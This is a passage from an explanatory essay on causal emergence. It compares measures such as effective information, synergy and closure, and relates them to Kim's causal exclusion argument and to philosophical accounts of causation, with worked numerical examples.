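EI is only one way to measure causation, and critics asked whether causal emergence was an artifact of that choice. In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) applied over a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics to a bipartite Markov chain, a simple model in which one set of states acts as causes and another as effects. Every measure was higher at the macro level in at least some cases.

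The two-block system from the previous section shows how this happens. It has eight states in two blocks of four and moves at random within its current block. For a cause and an effect in the same block, let s be the chance of the effect after the cause, a its average chance after the alternatives to that cause, and b its average chance over all states. With the eight states, s is 1/4, a is 3/28 and b is 1/8. With the two blocks as the states, s is 1, a is 0 and b is 1/2.

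| Measure | Formula | Eight states | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells (philosophy) | s − a | 0.14 | 1 |
| Suppes (philosophy), difference | s − b | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Suppes, ratio | s / b | 2 | 2 |
| Cheng (psychology) | (s − a) / (1 − a) | 0.16 | 1 |
| Lewis (philosophy) | s / a | 2.33 | infinite |
| Galton (statistics) | P(cause) × P(no cause) × (s − a) | 0.016 | 0.25 |

Five of the six measures are higher for the blocks than for the single states. Suppes's ratio gives a tie, because EI is the average of that ratio's base-2 logarithm, and EI is 1 bit at both levels here. This fits Comolatti and Hoel's finding that EI was the most conservative measure they tested. They also found that a micro level with no uncertainty usually leads to causal reduction.

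The agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent results would be. Comolatti and Hoel explain the agreement by showing that the measures all combine sufficiency and necessity, or their generalizations, determinism and degeneracy. Several turned out to be the same formula under different names. The measures also need an assumption about how often each cause occurs, since a and b are averages. So anyone who objects to Hoel's choice of interventions, or to scoring a microstate on the exact next microstate, can raise the same objection to most of the other measures.

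### Information that no single part carries

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) starts from a system's parts, such as neurons, birds or switches. It defines a feature of the whole as causally emergent if the feature carries information about the future that no single part carries. Synergy is information that several variables carry jointly and no smaller group of them carries.

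One of their examples works with any number of parts, so two light switches are enough to show it. The switches "match" if both are up or both are down. Every minute, both switches are set again. With probability 0.9, a matching pair stays matching and a mismatched pair stays mismatched. With probability 0.1, a matching pair becomes mismatched and a mismatched pair becomes matching. A coin toss then decides between the two positions that fit.

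| Now | Both up next | Both down next | Only first up next | Only second up next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Not matching | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Suppose all four positions are equally likely now, and an observer sees only that the first switch is up. The second switch is equally likely to be up or down, so the observer has to average the two rows, which gives each next position a probability of 0.25, the same as without looking. The observer also learns nothing about the next position from seeing only the second switch.

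An observer who sees both switches knows which row applies. Each row has an entropy of 1.469 bits, and the next position has an entropy of 2 bits, so the two switches together give 0.531 bits of information about the next position. All of this information is synergy. It doesn't help predict either switch on its own, since each is up next minute with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 in either row. Whether the switches match now predicts whether they'll match later, but neither switch can predict or be predicted on its own. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling.

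Downward causation differs from causal decoupling in that a feature of the whole predicts an individual part. If the rule instead moves the first switch up when the pair currently matches and down when it doesn't, while a coin toss sets the second, then the pair determines the first switch's next position, though neither switch alone carries any information about it. This rule is an XOR gate that acts on one of its own inputs. The total synergy is the sum of the downward causation and the causal decoupling.

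The definition also allows for degrees of emergence. A feature is emergent of order k if no group of k or fewer parts provides its information about the future. In a version of the example with three switches, where the system tends to preserve whether the number of switches that are up is even or odd, no pair of switches predicts anything, so the emergence is of order 2. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature of order k exactly when it has synergy of that order. A researcher can therefore find out whether a system has an emergent feature before guessing what the feature is.

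For the pair of switches, EI is 0.531 bits both for the four positions and for the two-state description "matching or not". Dividing by the maximum possible EI gives a CP of 0.27 for the positions and 0.53 for the two-state description, so the macro level is also causally emergent on Hoel's revised theory.

But synergy depends on what one counts as a part. We can describe the same four positions with two different variables, the position of the first switch and whether the two switches match. The second variable then predicts its own future by itself, and there is no synergy. The transition matrix has not changed, so EI and CP stay the same. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that, on their theory, emergence is always relative to how the system is divided into parts. The division is obvious for two switches, but in an electroencephalogram each electrode records a mixture of several brain sources,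 and it's less clear whether the parts are the electrodes or the sources.

Computing synergy directly is hard for large systems, so Rosas and colleagues also propose a simpler test. Take a feature V, measure how much it predicts its own future, and subtract what each part predicts about that future:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next)

If Ψ is positive, V is emergent. If Ψ is negative, the test is inconclusive, because the sum over the parts counts the same information once for every part that carries it. In a simulation of ten flocking birds, with the flock's center of mass as V, Ψ was positive when the birds avoided each other moderately. When they didn't avoid each other at all, the center was very predictable, but it could be predicted from so many of the individual birds that Ψ was negative.

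### What counts as synergy?

In Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, the problem with defining synergy comes down to counting unknowns. Suppose that two variables carry information about a target. Partial information decomposition, a framework that Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits that information into redundant information R, which either variable provides, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one provides, and synergy S:

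I(both; target) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(first; target) = R + U₁

I(second; target) = R + U₂

This gives three equations for four unknowns, so one of the four needs a separate definition. Researchers have proposed many, but Varley and Hoel report that none has become standard.

Williams and Beer define R as the average, over possible outcomes, of the least information that any one variable provides about each outcome. This definition compares only the amounts of information, not whether the variables provide the same information. For example, suppose there are two light switches in different houses, and each keeps its current position. Each switch provides 1 bit about the pair's next position, because it determines its own next position. One would expect each bit to be unique, with no synergy. But the smallest contribution is 1 bit for every outcome, so R is 1, U₁ and U₂ are 0, and S has to be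 1 for the total to reach 2 bits.

Varley and Hoel chose this definition anyway, because it never gives negative values and works for more than two variables. With it, they found that coarse-graining can turn redundant information into synergy even when total mutual information stays the same. For example, an XOR gate is more synergistic than the simpler gates it can be built from. This is a third kind of macro-level gain, besides gains in EI and CP, but its size depends on a disputed definition.

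Rosas and colleagues say that their simpler test works with any definition of synergy that has certain properties. One of these properties is that variables can't have more synergy about a summary of the future than about the whole future. This is enough to decide the case of the two houses. Whether the switches will match is a summary of their next positions, and the two switches provide 1 bit about it together and none separately. So they must have at least 1 bit of synergy about the full future. Ψ for "matching or not" is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and the feature doesn't predict either switch. By their criteria, whether the switches match is therefore an emergent, causally decoupled feature, even though the switches have nothing to do with each other.

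This result is hard to accept as emergence in any ordinary sense, and a newer definition avoids it. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, set all the micro variables uniformly at random and define synergy as what remains of EI after subtracting the EI of each variable:

synergy = EI(whole) − Σ EI(part)

This is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the two houses and 0.531 − 0 − 0 = 0.531 for the pair with the strange rule. So the new measure has different values in two cases that get the same result under Rosas and colleagues' criteria.

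Yang and colleagues also use random interventions because the axioms of partial information decomposition contradict each other when there are four or more variables, and the number of terms grows very quickly as variables are added. Random interventions make the variables independent, and Yang and colleagues argue that independent variables can't be redundant, which removes most of the terms. This is a reasonable way to define redundancy, but Williams and Beer's definition allows independent variables to be redundant, as in the example of the two houses.

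The synergy that Yang and colleagues define can't be negative. If we group variables into blocks, the synergy among all the variables equals the synergy among the blocks plus the synergy inside each block. Treating the strange pair as a single variable, for example, turns its 0.531 bits of synergy into that variable's ordinary influence on the future. They see causal emergence as this conversion of synergy into ordinary influence. Their method identifies groups of variables that act jointly, but it doesn't choose a best level. The dispute over uniform interventions also applies to it.

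### Levels that predict themselves

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth call a macro variable dynamically independent if knowing the microstates does not help predict its future once its own past is known. For a Markov chain in which every state occurs, this amounts to dynamical consistency.

An earlier paper, *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), proposed a way to search for such variables. Granger causality measures how much one variable's past improves the prediction of another's future. The paper suggests looking for the macro variables that minimize Granger causality from the micro level. A set of variables can be nearly independent of the micro level even if its members individually aren't. The numbers of foxes and rabbits on an island, for example, might together predict both populations' futures quite well, while the number of foxes alone would predict them poorly.

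This nearly reverses an older measure of Seth's, G-emergence, which has two requirements. The micro level must help predict the macro variable, and the macro variable must help predict itself even when the micro level is known. A coarse-graining can't meet the second requirement if the observer knows the full microstate, because the observer then knows the macrostate too. G-emergence can therefore appear only when the micro description is incomplete.

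Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, built on dynamical independence to explain when a natural system could be said to run software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the computer's transistors. Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of self-containment, or closure, to capture this.

A macro process has informational closure if the micro level doesn't improve predictions of it, which is Barnett and Seth's condition. Causal closure is defined using a model called an ε-machine, which groups together the possible histories of a process that give the same predictions for its future. These groups, called causal states, make the fewest distinctions that allow the best possible prediction. For a macro process, one can group macro histories by their predictions of the macro future, then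 group micro histories in the same way. If both give the same groups, the macro level already captures every micro distinction that matters to the macro process. Rosas and colleagues call this causal closure and prove that it is equivalent to informational closure.

Computational closure requires only that the macro process's ε-machine be a coarse-graining of the micro one. Informational closure implies it for coarse-grainings of the system's current state, but not the other way round. For example, a device might display the result of one coin toss after already making the next toss inside. The displayed results are random, so the display's ε-machine has a single state, which is a coarse-graining of any ε-machine. The display is therefore computationally closed, but it isn't informationally closed, because someone who looks inside the device can predict the next result perfectly.

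Most systems have many closed levels, and these form a lattice, a hierarchy in which each pair of levels has a common refinement and a common coarsening. For example, suppose someone wanders at random through a network of five communities, two with ten members each and three with twenty, and moves between communities less often than within them. Knowing the present community is enough to predict the next one, and knowing its size is enough to predict the size of the next. Both levels are therefore closed, and the level of sizes is coarser than the level of communities.

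Rosas and colleagues also analyze the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which units are either +1 or −1. The network stores patterns in the strengths of its connections. Write pⱼ for the value of unit j in a stored pattern, and Z for how closely the network's current state overlaps with that pattern, from −1 to 1. The connection between two units is the sum, over all patterns, of the product of their values, divided by the number of units. From this it follows that

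input to unit j = Σ pⱼ Z, summed over the patterns

The probabilities of the next state depend only on the inputs, and so only on the overlaps. If a network has 1,000 units and five stored patterns, five overlaps are enough to predict how it will retrieve a memory.

Closure alone can also be too easy to achieve. A coin tossed every minute is a closed process, since nothing else in the world helps to predict it, but it has no causal structure. Two copies of the same process count as two closed levels. Rosas and colleagues address both problems by comparing ε-machines. The coin has the same ε-machine as a process that never changes, and the two copies have the same ε-machine as each other. They propose the lattice of ε-machines as the blueprint of a system, though they acknowledge that estimating the machines from data is hard for large systems. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across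 the sciences, says it's unclear how these closures relate to emergence in the sense of novelty.

Symmetry can explain where such hierarchies come from. Rosas (2026), in *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction*, considers systems whose dynamics stay the same when one exchanges certain states. Suppose a group of exchanges g leaves the transition matrix unchanged, so that p(gi, gj) = p(i, j), and put all the states that these exchanges can turn into one another in the same class. Then for any class B,

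Σ p(gi, j) = Σ p(gi, gj) = Σ p(i, j), each summed over j in B

The first step holds because g only reorders the members of B, so i and gi have the same chance of leading to B. This is the condition for dynamical consistency.

In the Ehrenfest model of diffusion, for example, ten particles sit in two chambers, and at every step one particle, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber. The particles are interchangeable, so the number in the left chamber is a closed level, with 11 states instead of 1,024. If five particles are red and five are blue, treating only particles of the same color as interchangeable gives an intermediate level with 36 states. A smaller group of exchanges preserves more detail, and in an earlier version of the work, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) shows that the subgroups of the symmetry group determine the hierarchy of levels.

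Symmetry is sufficient for closed levels but not necessary. In one three-state system, state 1 leads to states 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, state 2 leads to them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and state 3 always leads to itself. Grouping states 1 and 2 is consistent even though exchanging them changes the transition matrix.

### Self-contained levels and CP

In the Ehrenfest model, CP rises from 0.67 for the 1,024 positions to 0.76 for the number of particles on the left, so CP and closure favor the same level. EI falls from 6.68 bits to 2.62, so the change of level is causal reduction in the first version of Hoel's theory.

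But a level can be closed and still add nothing to CP. For the switches in different houses, "matching or not" is closed, because switches that match now always match later. The four positions already have a CP of 1, since each leads to exactly one position and no two lead to the same one. The two-state level also has a CP of 1, so it adds nothing. It is closed by Rosas and colleagues' definition and an emergent feature by their 2020 criteria, but it has no synergy by Yang and colleagues' account and is not emergent by Hoel's.

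The same holds for any system in which each state leads to exactly one state and no two states lead to the same one. If a computer's circuits worked this way, the program it runs would add nothing to CP, however well it screened off the electrons. But real computers lose information. For example, an addition that overwrites its inputs leaves a 5 whether it added 1 + 4 or 2 + 3. The program may then raise CP by ignoring distinctions that the circuits erase. This makes a program's causal contribution depend on how much information the hardware discards, whereas closure only requires that the program follow its own rules.

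A closed level can also have a lower CP than the level below it. One example is a system made up of a switch that never moves and a coin that someone tosses every minute. The four combined states have a CP of 0.5, the switch alone has a CP of 1, and the coin alone has a CP of 0, but all three descriptions are closed. Conversely, merging the motor's cool and hot states raised CP even though the merged level isn't closed, so neither closure nor a higher CP implies the other.

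### Reversibility and exclusion

Jiang Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing groupings one by one. As Liu and Zhang describe it, their measure uses the singular values of the transition matrix to show that coarse-graining can bring a system closer to being reversible. A system is reversible if you can always work out its previous state from its present one, in which case all its singular values are 1. The pair of switches with the strange rule has singular values of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The zeros correspond to distinctions that disappear after one step, such as whether the first switch is up. The average is 0.45 over all four values and 0.9 over the two nonzero ones, so a two-state description is closer to reversible. The switches in different houses are already reversible, so coarse-graining doesn't help, as with CP. In a less tidy system, many values will be small but not zero, and the number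 of macrostates depends on the chosen cutoff.

Integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness, is the strictest about levels. It measures how much causal structure a system loses when cut into parts. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) compares this quantity across scales, and Varley and Hoel report that it can rise at macro scales for the same reasons as EI. Among overlapping sets of elements, at every grain of space and time, the theory's exclusion rule counts only the one with the most integrated information as a conscious system. The rule rests on the claim that each experience has definite borders and a definite grain. The measure doesn't imply the rule, so someone who rejected the claim could keep all the numbers and allow several levels.

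### Are measures based on observed data causal?

Hoel's approach relies on interventions because, as Varley and Hoel explain, if an experimenter sets a system's state at random, that state and what follows cannot share a common cause, so any correlation between them must come from the intervention. Measures that use recorded data lack this protection. Yang and colleagues object to Granger causality, and to the synergy measures that depend on it, because a hidden common cause can make one variable predict another without affecting it.

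Rosas and colleagues have a good reply for some cases. Their measures need only the joint probabilities of the present and future states, which can come from observation or from interventions. If the recording covers the whole system and nothing outside affects it, observing a state and setting it give the same probabilities for what follows. They also object that Hoel's uniform interventions count transitions the system may never make, and that researchers rarely know the full transition matrix. Varley and Hoel themselves used a system's long-run frequencies in their work on synergy.

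This reply works for a simulated flock, where the researcher can record everything, but not for recordings from a few dozen electrodes on a brain. Rosas and colleagues concede that the two approaches can give radically different results if there are hidden variables, and they leave the problem to future work. The dispute matters less for closure, because dynamical consistency depends only on the transition matrix, although researchers still have to know that matrix.

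Liu and Zhang express their two requirements for emergence in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, so that the requirements also apply to systems without dynamics. In one of their examples, two networks of 450 nodes are each grouped into 9 communities. Grouping improves efficiency, density of links and clustering in the first network but worsens all three in the second. So coarse-graining isn't enough for emergence, and an emergence claim has to specify both the grouping and the property. Under their framework, each field decides which properties matter, and the measures in this table also differ in which properties count.

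| Measure | Question | Distribution assumed | One level or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| EI, first version | How much does setting a state reveal about the next one? | Every state of each level equally often | One, the highest |
| CP | How reliable and distinctive are a level's causes for its size? | Usually every state equally often; the long-run frequencies in one example | Several |
| Comolatti and Hoel's other measures | Does a cause make its effect more likely? | The modeler's choice | A score for each level |
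| Synergy (Rosas and colleagues, 2020) | Does the whole predict something that no part predicts? | Observed or interventional | Many possible features |
| Partial effective information decomposition | How much EI do variables carry only jointly? | Every microstate equally often | Groups of variables, no best level |
| Dynamical independence | Does the micro level help to predict the macro level? | Observed frequencies | Many |
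| Informational, causal and computational closure | Does a level contain its own causes or computations? | Long-run frequencies; none for consistent groupings | Many, in a lattice |
| Approximate dynamical reversibility | How close is the system to running backwards? | None beyond the transition matrix | One number of states for each cutoff |
| Integrated information | What does cutting the system into parts destroy? | Every state equally often | One, which excludes all that overlap with it |

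## Does a higher score show that macro-level causes are real?

The measures can rank descriptions, but whether macrostates are real causes is an older dispute in philosophy. The best-known case against macro causes is the causal exclusion argument of philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who asked whether thoughts can cause anything if they aren't simply physical states. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* quotes his 1991 question: if every physical event has a physical cause, "how is a mental cause also possible?"

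### Kim's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives the first three premises as the core of Kim's 2005 version, in which the fourth is implicit.

1. Supervenience: every higher-level state has a physical base, and it can't change unless the base changes.
2. Closure: every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
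3. Exclusion: an event with one sufficient cause has no other, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets reach the heart at the same moment.
4. Higher-level states and their bases don't routinely overdetermine events in this way.
5. Therefore, a higher-level state that is distinct from its physical base causes no physical event.

Kim took it as obvious that thoughts have effects, and inferred that mental states must be reducible to physical ones.

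Hoel's example of a thermostat that reads 20°C applies the argument outside the mind. The room's temperature seems to cause the reading. But the temperature depends on the arrangement of the air particles, and the reading depends on the arrangement of the atoms in the thermostat. By closure, the air particles are a sufficient cause of the atoms' arrangement. By exclusion, the temperature is then not a further cause.

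*Mental causation in a physical world* (2023) notes that the argument applies wherever one level supervenes on another, and reports Bontly's conclusion that only the properties of fundamental particles would then be causes. Hoel, in *Now published*, a 2025 newsletter post, describes the worry as causation "draining away" to the bottom level. He points out that scientists readily say a gene causes a disease, even though a gene is just a set of molecules.

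### Which premise does Hoel reject?

Hoel accepts supervenience in every version of his theory. In the first version he also accepts exclusion, but argues that the macrostate can exclude the microstate as a cause. He can accept closure too. In the merging chain, where states 1 to 7 all go to state 1, every microstate is sufficient for the next one, yet the two-state description has higher EI. He rejects an assumption that Kim builds into the exclusion premise, that being sufficient is enough for a cause to exclude its competitors. Hoel instead uses EI to decide which cause excludes the others, and EI is lower when causes aren't necessary for their effects, even if they are sufficient.

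In Causal Emergence 2.0, Hoel rejects exclusion itself, since the levels no longer compete. He still doesn't deny closure. He notes that some theories of emergence require physics to be incomplete, which he calls controversial, and that his own macro levels are fully reducible.

Hoel uses the thermostat to argue that reducibility doesn't matter, because prediction isn't causation. In his view, the exact arrangement of the particles can be enough to predict the reading but still be a poor answer to what caused it, because that exact arrangement wasn't necessary.

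Kim thought of a cause as something that produces its effect, so his side can reasonably reply that these particles did produce this reading, whatever other particles might have done. On that view it doesn't matter whether the cause was necessary, though it matters a great deal if causing means making a difference. CP includes necessity by definition, so a higher CP can't persuade anyone who holds Kim's view.

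### Macro causes without a score

Philosophers were defending macro causes long before Hoel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* mentions several strategies, such as changing the account of causation.

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes everything the effect needed and nothing more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red is shown a scarlet triangle, and it pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but red is the better cause because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. A cause can also be too general. "Colored" would leave out something that mattered, since the pigeon ignores blue.

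Christian List and Peter Menzies reached a similar result in 2009 by defining a cause as a difference-maker. A state makes a difference to an effect if, in the situations closest to the actual one, the effect occurs when the state is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. The room's temperature makes a difference to the thermostat's reading, because the reading would have been different if the room hadn't been at 20°C. The exact arrangement of the particles doesn't, because the room would still have been at 20°C with a slightly different arrangement, and the reading would have been the same.

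This is exclusion from above, as in Hoel's first version, but it holds only for one effect at a time. If we ask why a particular atom in the sensor is where it is, the arrangement of the particles makes the difference and the temperature doesn't.

The philosopher James Woodward, known for his influential account of causation by intervention, added specificity and stability as considerations in a 2010 paper on causation in biology. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause than its on/off switch because its many positions correspond to many different stations, which gives finer control. A causal relation is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change.

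EI adds something to all three accounts. It puts a number on specificity, as in Hoel's comparison of a dial and a switch. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, notes that EI closely resembles a measure of causal specificity that Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed for biology. Causal Emergence 2.0 gives up this advantage, since the dial and the switch now tie. (Hoel does call one minus degeneracy "specificity", but he means that different causes have different effects, however few causes there are.)

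Scores also help with noise. List and Menzies' test gives a yes or a no, and in the network of noisy gates the answer is unclear, because one pair comes on 9% of the time even when the other is off. A graded measure can still compare the two levels. Switching on a whole pair raises the other pair's chance of coming on by 0.91, while switching on gate A alone, with gate B on half the time, raises gate C's chance of coming on by only 0.35. A search over groupings can also find candidates that nobody had thought to propose.

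But EI leaves out some of what makes these accounts convincing. Suppose the pigeon sees eight shades equally often, four of them red. The exact shade gives 1 bit of information about whether the pigeon pecks, and so does the division into red and not red, so EI doesn't favor red over scarlet. If only three of the shades are red, the exact shade gives 0.954 bits and the division still gives 1, so EI favors red. Yablo's reason for preferring red is the same in both cases. The version of CP that uses sufficiency and necessity does better. When four shades are red, it gives 4/7 for the exact shades and 1 for the division into red and not red.

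EI is also an average over a whole system and uses the same grouping for causes and effects, while proportionality and difference-making concern particular effects. In the motor that can be cool, hot or burnt out, merging cool and hot gives the highest EI. But "it was hot" is the proportional answer to why the motor burnt out, since a cool motor never burns out at the next step. Neither EI nor CP measures stability. Both are calculated from a fixed transition matrix, so a light switch can score perfectly even though it won't work in a power cut.

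### Is the emergence only in the description?

Dewhurst accepts that EI measures causation in Woodward's sense, as how reliably one can bring about a result by intervening. He doubts that this is what people hope for from "causal emergence", since many of them want mental states to have causal powers beyond those of the brain states they depend on. Woodward's account is about how scientists use causal claims and isn't meant to settle whether a macrostate has extra powers. Dewhurst concludes that a higher EI supports new causal explanations at the macro level but not new causal powers.

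Dewhurst has a separate argument for those who do think that interventions reveal powers. Nobody can set a macrostate without setting some microstate, so any macro intervention is also a micro intervention. If the macro level gained causal power, there should therefore be a matching gain at the micro level. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several things at once "fat-handed", and this is usually a flaw in an experiment. Woodward has answered that an intervention on a variable is allowed to change whatever that variable supervenes on, because this is unavoidable. Dewhurst calls the debate ongoing. If Woodward is right, macro causes are legitimate, but this doesn't give the macro level any extra causal power.

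Dewhurst therefore concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that the higher-level description helps people, whose abilities are limited, explain or predict more, but adds nothing to the world. The published version, *Causal emergence from effective information* (Dewhurst, 2021), reaches the same conclusion and calls this kind of emergence "not as exciting as it first seems".

Something can be epistemic without being invented. Dewhurst's draft connects EI to Dennett's idea of real patterns. According to James Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up*, Dennett meant this idea to justify talk of beliefs and desires within a scientific picture of the world. Dewhurst uses a stricter definition by Ladyman and Don Ross. On this definition, a pattern is real if it supports predictions from some physically possible point of view, and if it records something about a system more efficiently than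 an item-by-item list, including some aspect that one couldn't track without it.

The noisy chain has such a pattern. Recording which of the seven states it is in every minute for an hour takes about 168 bits. One bit, for whether it is among the first seven, is enough to predict that it will never reach state 8. This fact about the chain doesn't depend on a choice of intervention distribution.

A system can have many real patterns, though, so they don't single out one level. In *Patterns, Information, and Causation*, Andersen (2017) hoped to use information theory to identify a pattern's "privileged grain size or level", and Dewhurst suggests that EI could be the method she was looking for. He also reports that she concedes people with different interests may divide the world into different patterns.

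Dewhurst's choice between epistemic emergence and new powers leaves out a middle position. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, defines metaphysical emergence as material dependence on a micro-configuration combined with some autonomy, both in existence and in causation. In her weaker variety, the macrostate has only some of its base's causal powers and no new ones. The effects shared by all the microstates in a group are a natural example, and they don't depend on an observer. This weaker emergence suits Hoel's macrostates well, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that higher levels contribute additional causal power, since the macrostate has fewer powers than its base.

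The stronger alternative looks worse for Hoel. *Causal emergence and epiphenomenal emergence* argues that a property can't both follow by law from its base and have causal powers that the base lacks. If so, Hoel can't claim such powers, because he accepts supervenience. A reply on The Intrinsic Perspective, apparently Hoel's, calls causal emergence "neither strong nor weak", saying it falls between the usual categories.

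### What a reductionist already accepts

Aaronson thought much of the quarrel was unnecessary. He had told Quanta that the world's most orthodox reductionist would find little to disagree with in one of Hoel's essays, and Hoel asked why reductionists then kept disagreeing. Aaronson answered that they accept higher-level causes and reject only the claim that such causes are surprising or a problem for physics. He gave the example of scratching his nose because it itched, not because of the Standard Model of particle physics. Physics also determines the behavior of the particles in his nose, or at least its probabilities. He saw no contradiction between these two claims and thought a large network of mechanisms connects them.

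This position is sensible, but it requires a further commitment. By Kim's argument, the itch caused the scratch only if the itch is nothing over and above a physical state, or if exclusion is false. A reductionist can choose either option, and neither needs EI. So Hoel's sharpest critic already agrees with him that itches and temperatures are causes. They disagree about whether a macro level can do better than a complete micro description.

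### What happens when the uncertainty is gone

Hoel's gains in effective information come from reducing uncertainty, so they disappear when there is none to reduce, as in a system where every microstate has exactly one successor and no two microstates share a successor.

The noisy chain can be turned into such a system without changing what it does. Suppose the apparently random movement among the first seven states is controlled by a hidden wheel with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6. At each step, the system moves around the ring of seven states by the number of places the wheel shows, and the wheel then turns one notch. The wheel has no effect on state 8. There are now 8 × 7 = 56 combined states. Each leads to exactly one state, and no two lead to the same one, so EI is log₂ 56, or 5.81 bits, and CP is 1. The two-state description still has an EI of 1 bit and a CP of 1, so there is no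 causal emergence under either version of the theory.

Someone who can't see the wheel and has to treat its positions as equally likely gets back the original table, with an EI of 0.544 bits and a CP of 0.18, and causal emergence returns. Under the equations of classical mechanics, an isolated system behaves much like the chain with the wheel included, since each exact state has one successor and one predecessor.

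Hoel leaves open whether nature is deterministic, and points out that chaotic systems can amplify even a little real indeterminism. His main answer is that, even if all the uncertainty were ignorance, it would vanish only in a closed model of the entire universe. Nothing would exist outside that system to intervene on it, so causation would vanish too. Ordinary scientific models describe open systems, where the macro-level gains remain.

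Reutlinger (2017), in *Are causal facts really explanatorily emergent?*, attributes to Ladyman and Ross the view that there are causal facts in the higher-level sciences but none in fundamental physics. He accepts this but rejects their further claim that the higher-level facts are explanatorily emergent. If this view is right, Kim's argument fails at the fundamental level, because there are no causes there to exclude the higher-level ones. But then there is also no micro score for the macro score to exceed.

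The claim that only a model of the whole universe could remove the uncertainty is too strong, however. A full description of the system and isolation for one step are enough. The chain with the wheel, for example, has 56 states, and an experimenter outside it can set any of them. Real brains and rooms are never isolated like this, so in practice scientists will keep finding noise. Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that their "microscale" needn't be fundamental physics and could be, say, individual synapses. A gain over synapses may be well worth knowing about, but a macro description that beats an incomplete physical one doesn't refute Kim's premise, which is about the complete physical base.

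The philosophers' accounts don't have this weakness. In the chain with the wheel, 49 of the 56 states put the system in the cluster. Any one of them is sufficient for the system to be in the cluster a minute later, but its necessity is only 7/55, or 0.13, because 48 of the other 55 states would have led to the same result. "In the cluster" is both sufficient and necessary, so the macrostate is still the proportional cause and makes the difference, even without noise or merging. CP doesn't measure this, because it rates each microstate by the exact microstate that follows.

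The thermostat is the same kind of case. In a sealed, perfectly deterministic room, the temperature would still explain the thermostat's reading better than a list of the particles would, but there would be no causal emergence by Hoel's measure. His best example therefore supports the views of Yablo, List and Menzies more than it supports EI or CP.

### Which kind of privilege is left?

A level could be privileged in any of four senses, and the safest is that it is a useful compression, because real patterns don't depend on noise or on a choice of interventions. The claim that a level is self-contained is equally secure where it holds, but it is established by dynamical consistency rather than by a high score.

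A macro level can also be a stronger cause, but only relative to a particular micro description, a measure and the experimenter's weighting of the interventions. The claim can fail when someone describes the system more fully. In this limited form, the claim can help a scientist choose between recording single neurons and recording groups of them.

The claim that one level is uniquely correct fails. It required the exclusion premise, which Hoel has given up. In accounts that don't use a score, the right level depends on the effect being explained. For example, the temperature of a room explains the thermostat's reading, but the particular molecules that hit a speck of dust in that room explain its sudden jump.

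## What has been found in biological networks and artificial neural networks?

Scientists need results from real data if they want to use these scores to choose between recording single neurons and recording groups of them. Most of the systems in this debate have been small, with a known transition matrix, but since 2019 researchers have looked for causal emergence in protein networks, schools of fish and artificial neural networks. Hoel and his collaborators compute effective information (EI) and look for groupings that raise it, whereas most recent work on learning systems uses "causal emergence" to mean synergy among a system's parts.

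### Random walkers on real networks

Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Uncertainty and causal emergence in complex networks*, computed EI for 84 networks from public databases, including metabolic networks, power grids and citation records. A network doesn't come with a transition matrix, so they treated each node as a state and imagined a walker moving between nodes by following links at random.

In an airline network with one hub and seven other airports connected only to it, the walker must fly to the hub from any of the seven, and from the hub is equally likely to fly to any of them. EI is 0.544 bits, the same as for the merging chain, because the only fact about the walker's position that helps predict the next flight is whether it is the hub. If we group the seven airports into one node, the walker alternates between two nodes and EI is 1 bit. Klein and Hoel report that this two-node description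 is the best one for star-shaped networks in general.

In random networks, by contrast, every pair of nodes has the same probability p of being linked, and EI levels off at −log₂ p as the network grows. For p = 0.01 that is about 6.6 bits. Klein and Hoel found no causal emergence in such networks. They also grew networks in which new nodes were more likely to link to well-connected ones. Grouping nodes raised EI only if this tendency was stronger than the one that produces scale-free networks.

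Among the real networks, biological ones had the lowest average effectiveness and technological ones the highest. Klein and Hoel then compared causal emergence in these two categories. The networks had up to 40,000 nodes, too many for a full search, so the researchers sampled connected groups of 50 to 200 nodes and kept merging nearby nodes as long as EI rose. The biological samples showed significantly more causal emergence, and the difference increased with sample size.

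It's harder to say what this means for a cell or a brain. The walker is in one place at a time, whereas many neurons can be active at once. A group of 200 on/off neurons has 2²⁰⁰ possible states, but this method represents only 200. The score therefore measures how specific the wiring is, and the real dynamics could be quite different. Klein and Hoel warn that EI has a valid interpretation only if the links represent actual dependencies, such as causal relationships.

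Their check on the groupings is also weak. They average the nodes in a group according to how often the walker visits each of them in the long run, and reject a group if the coarse network makes wrong predictions at 500 steps. But with these weights the long-run predictions are right for any grouping. Write πᵢ for the long-run frequency of node i, π(A) for the total frequency of group A, and T̂ for the grouped transition matrix. Then

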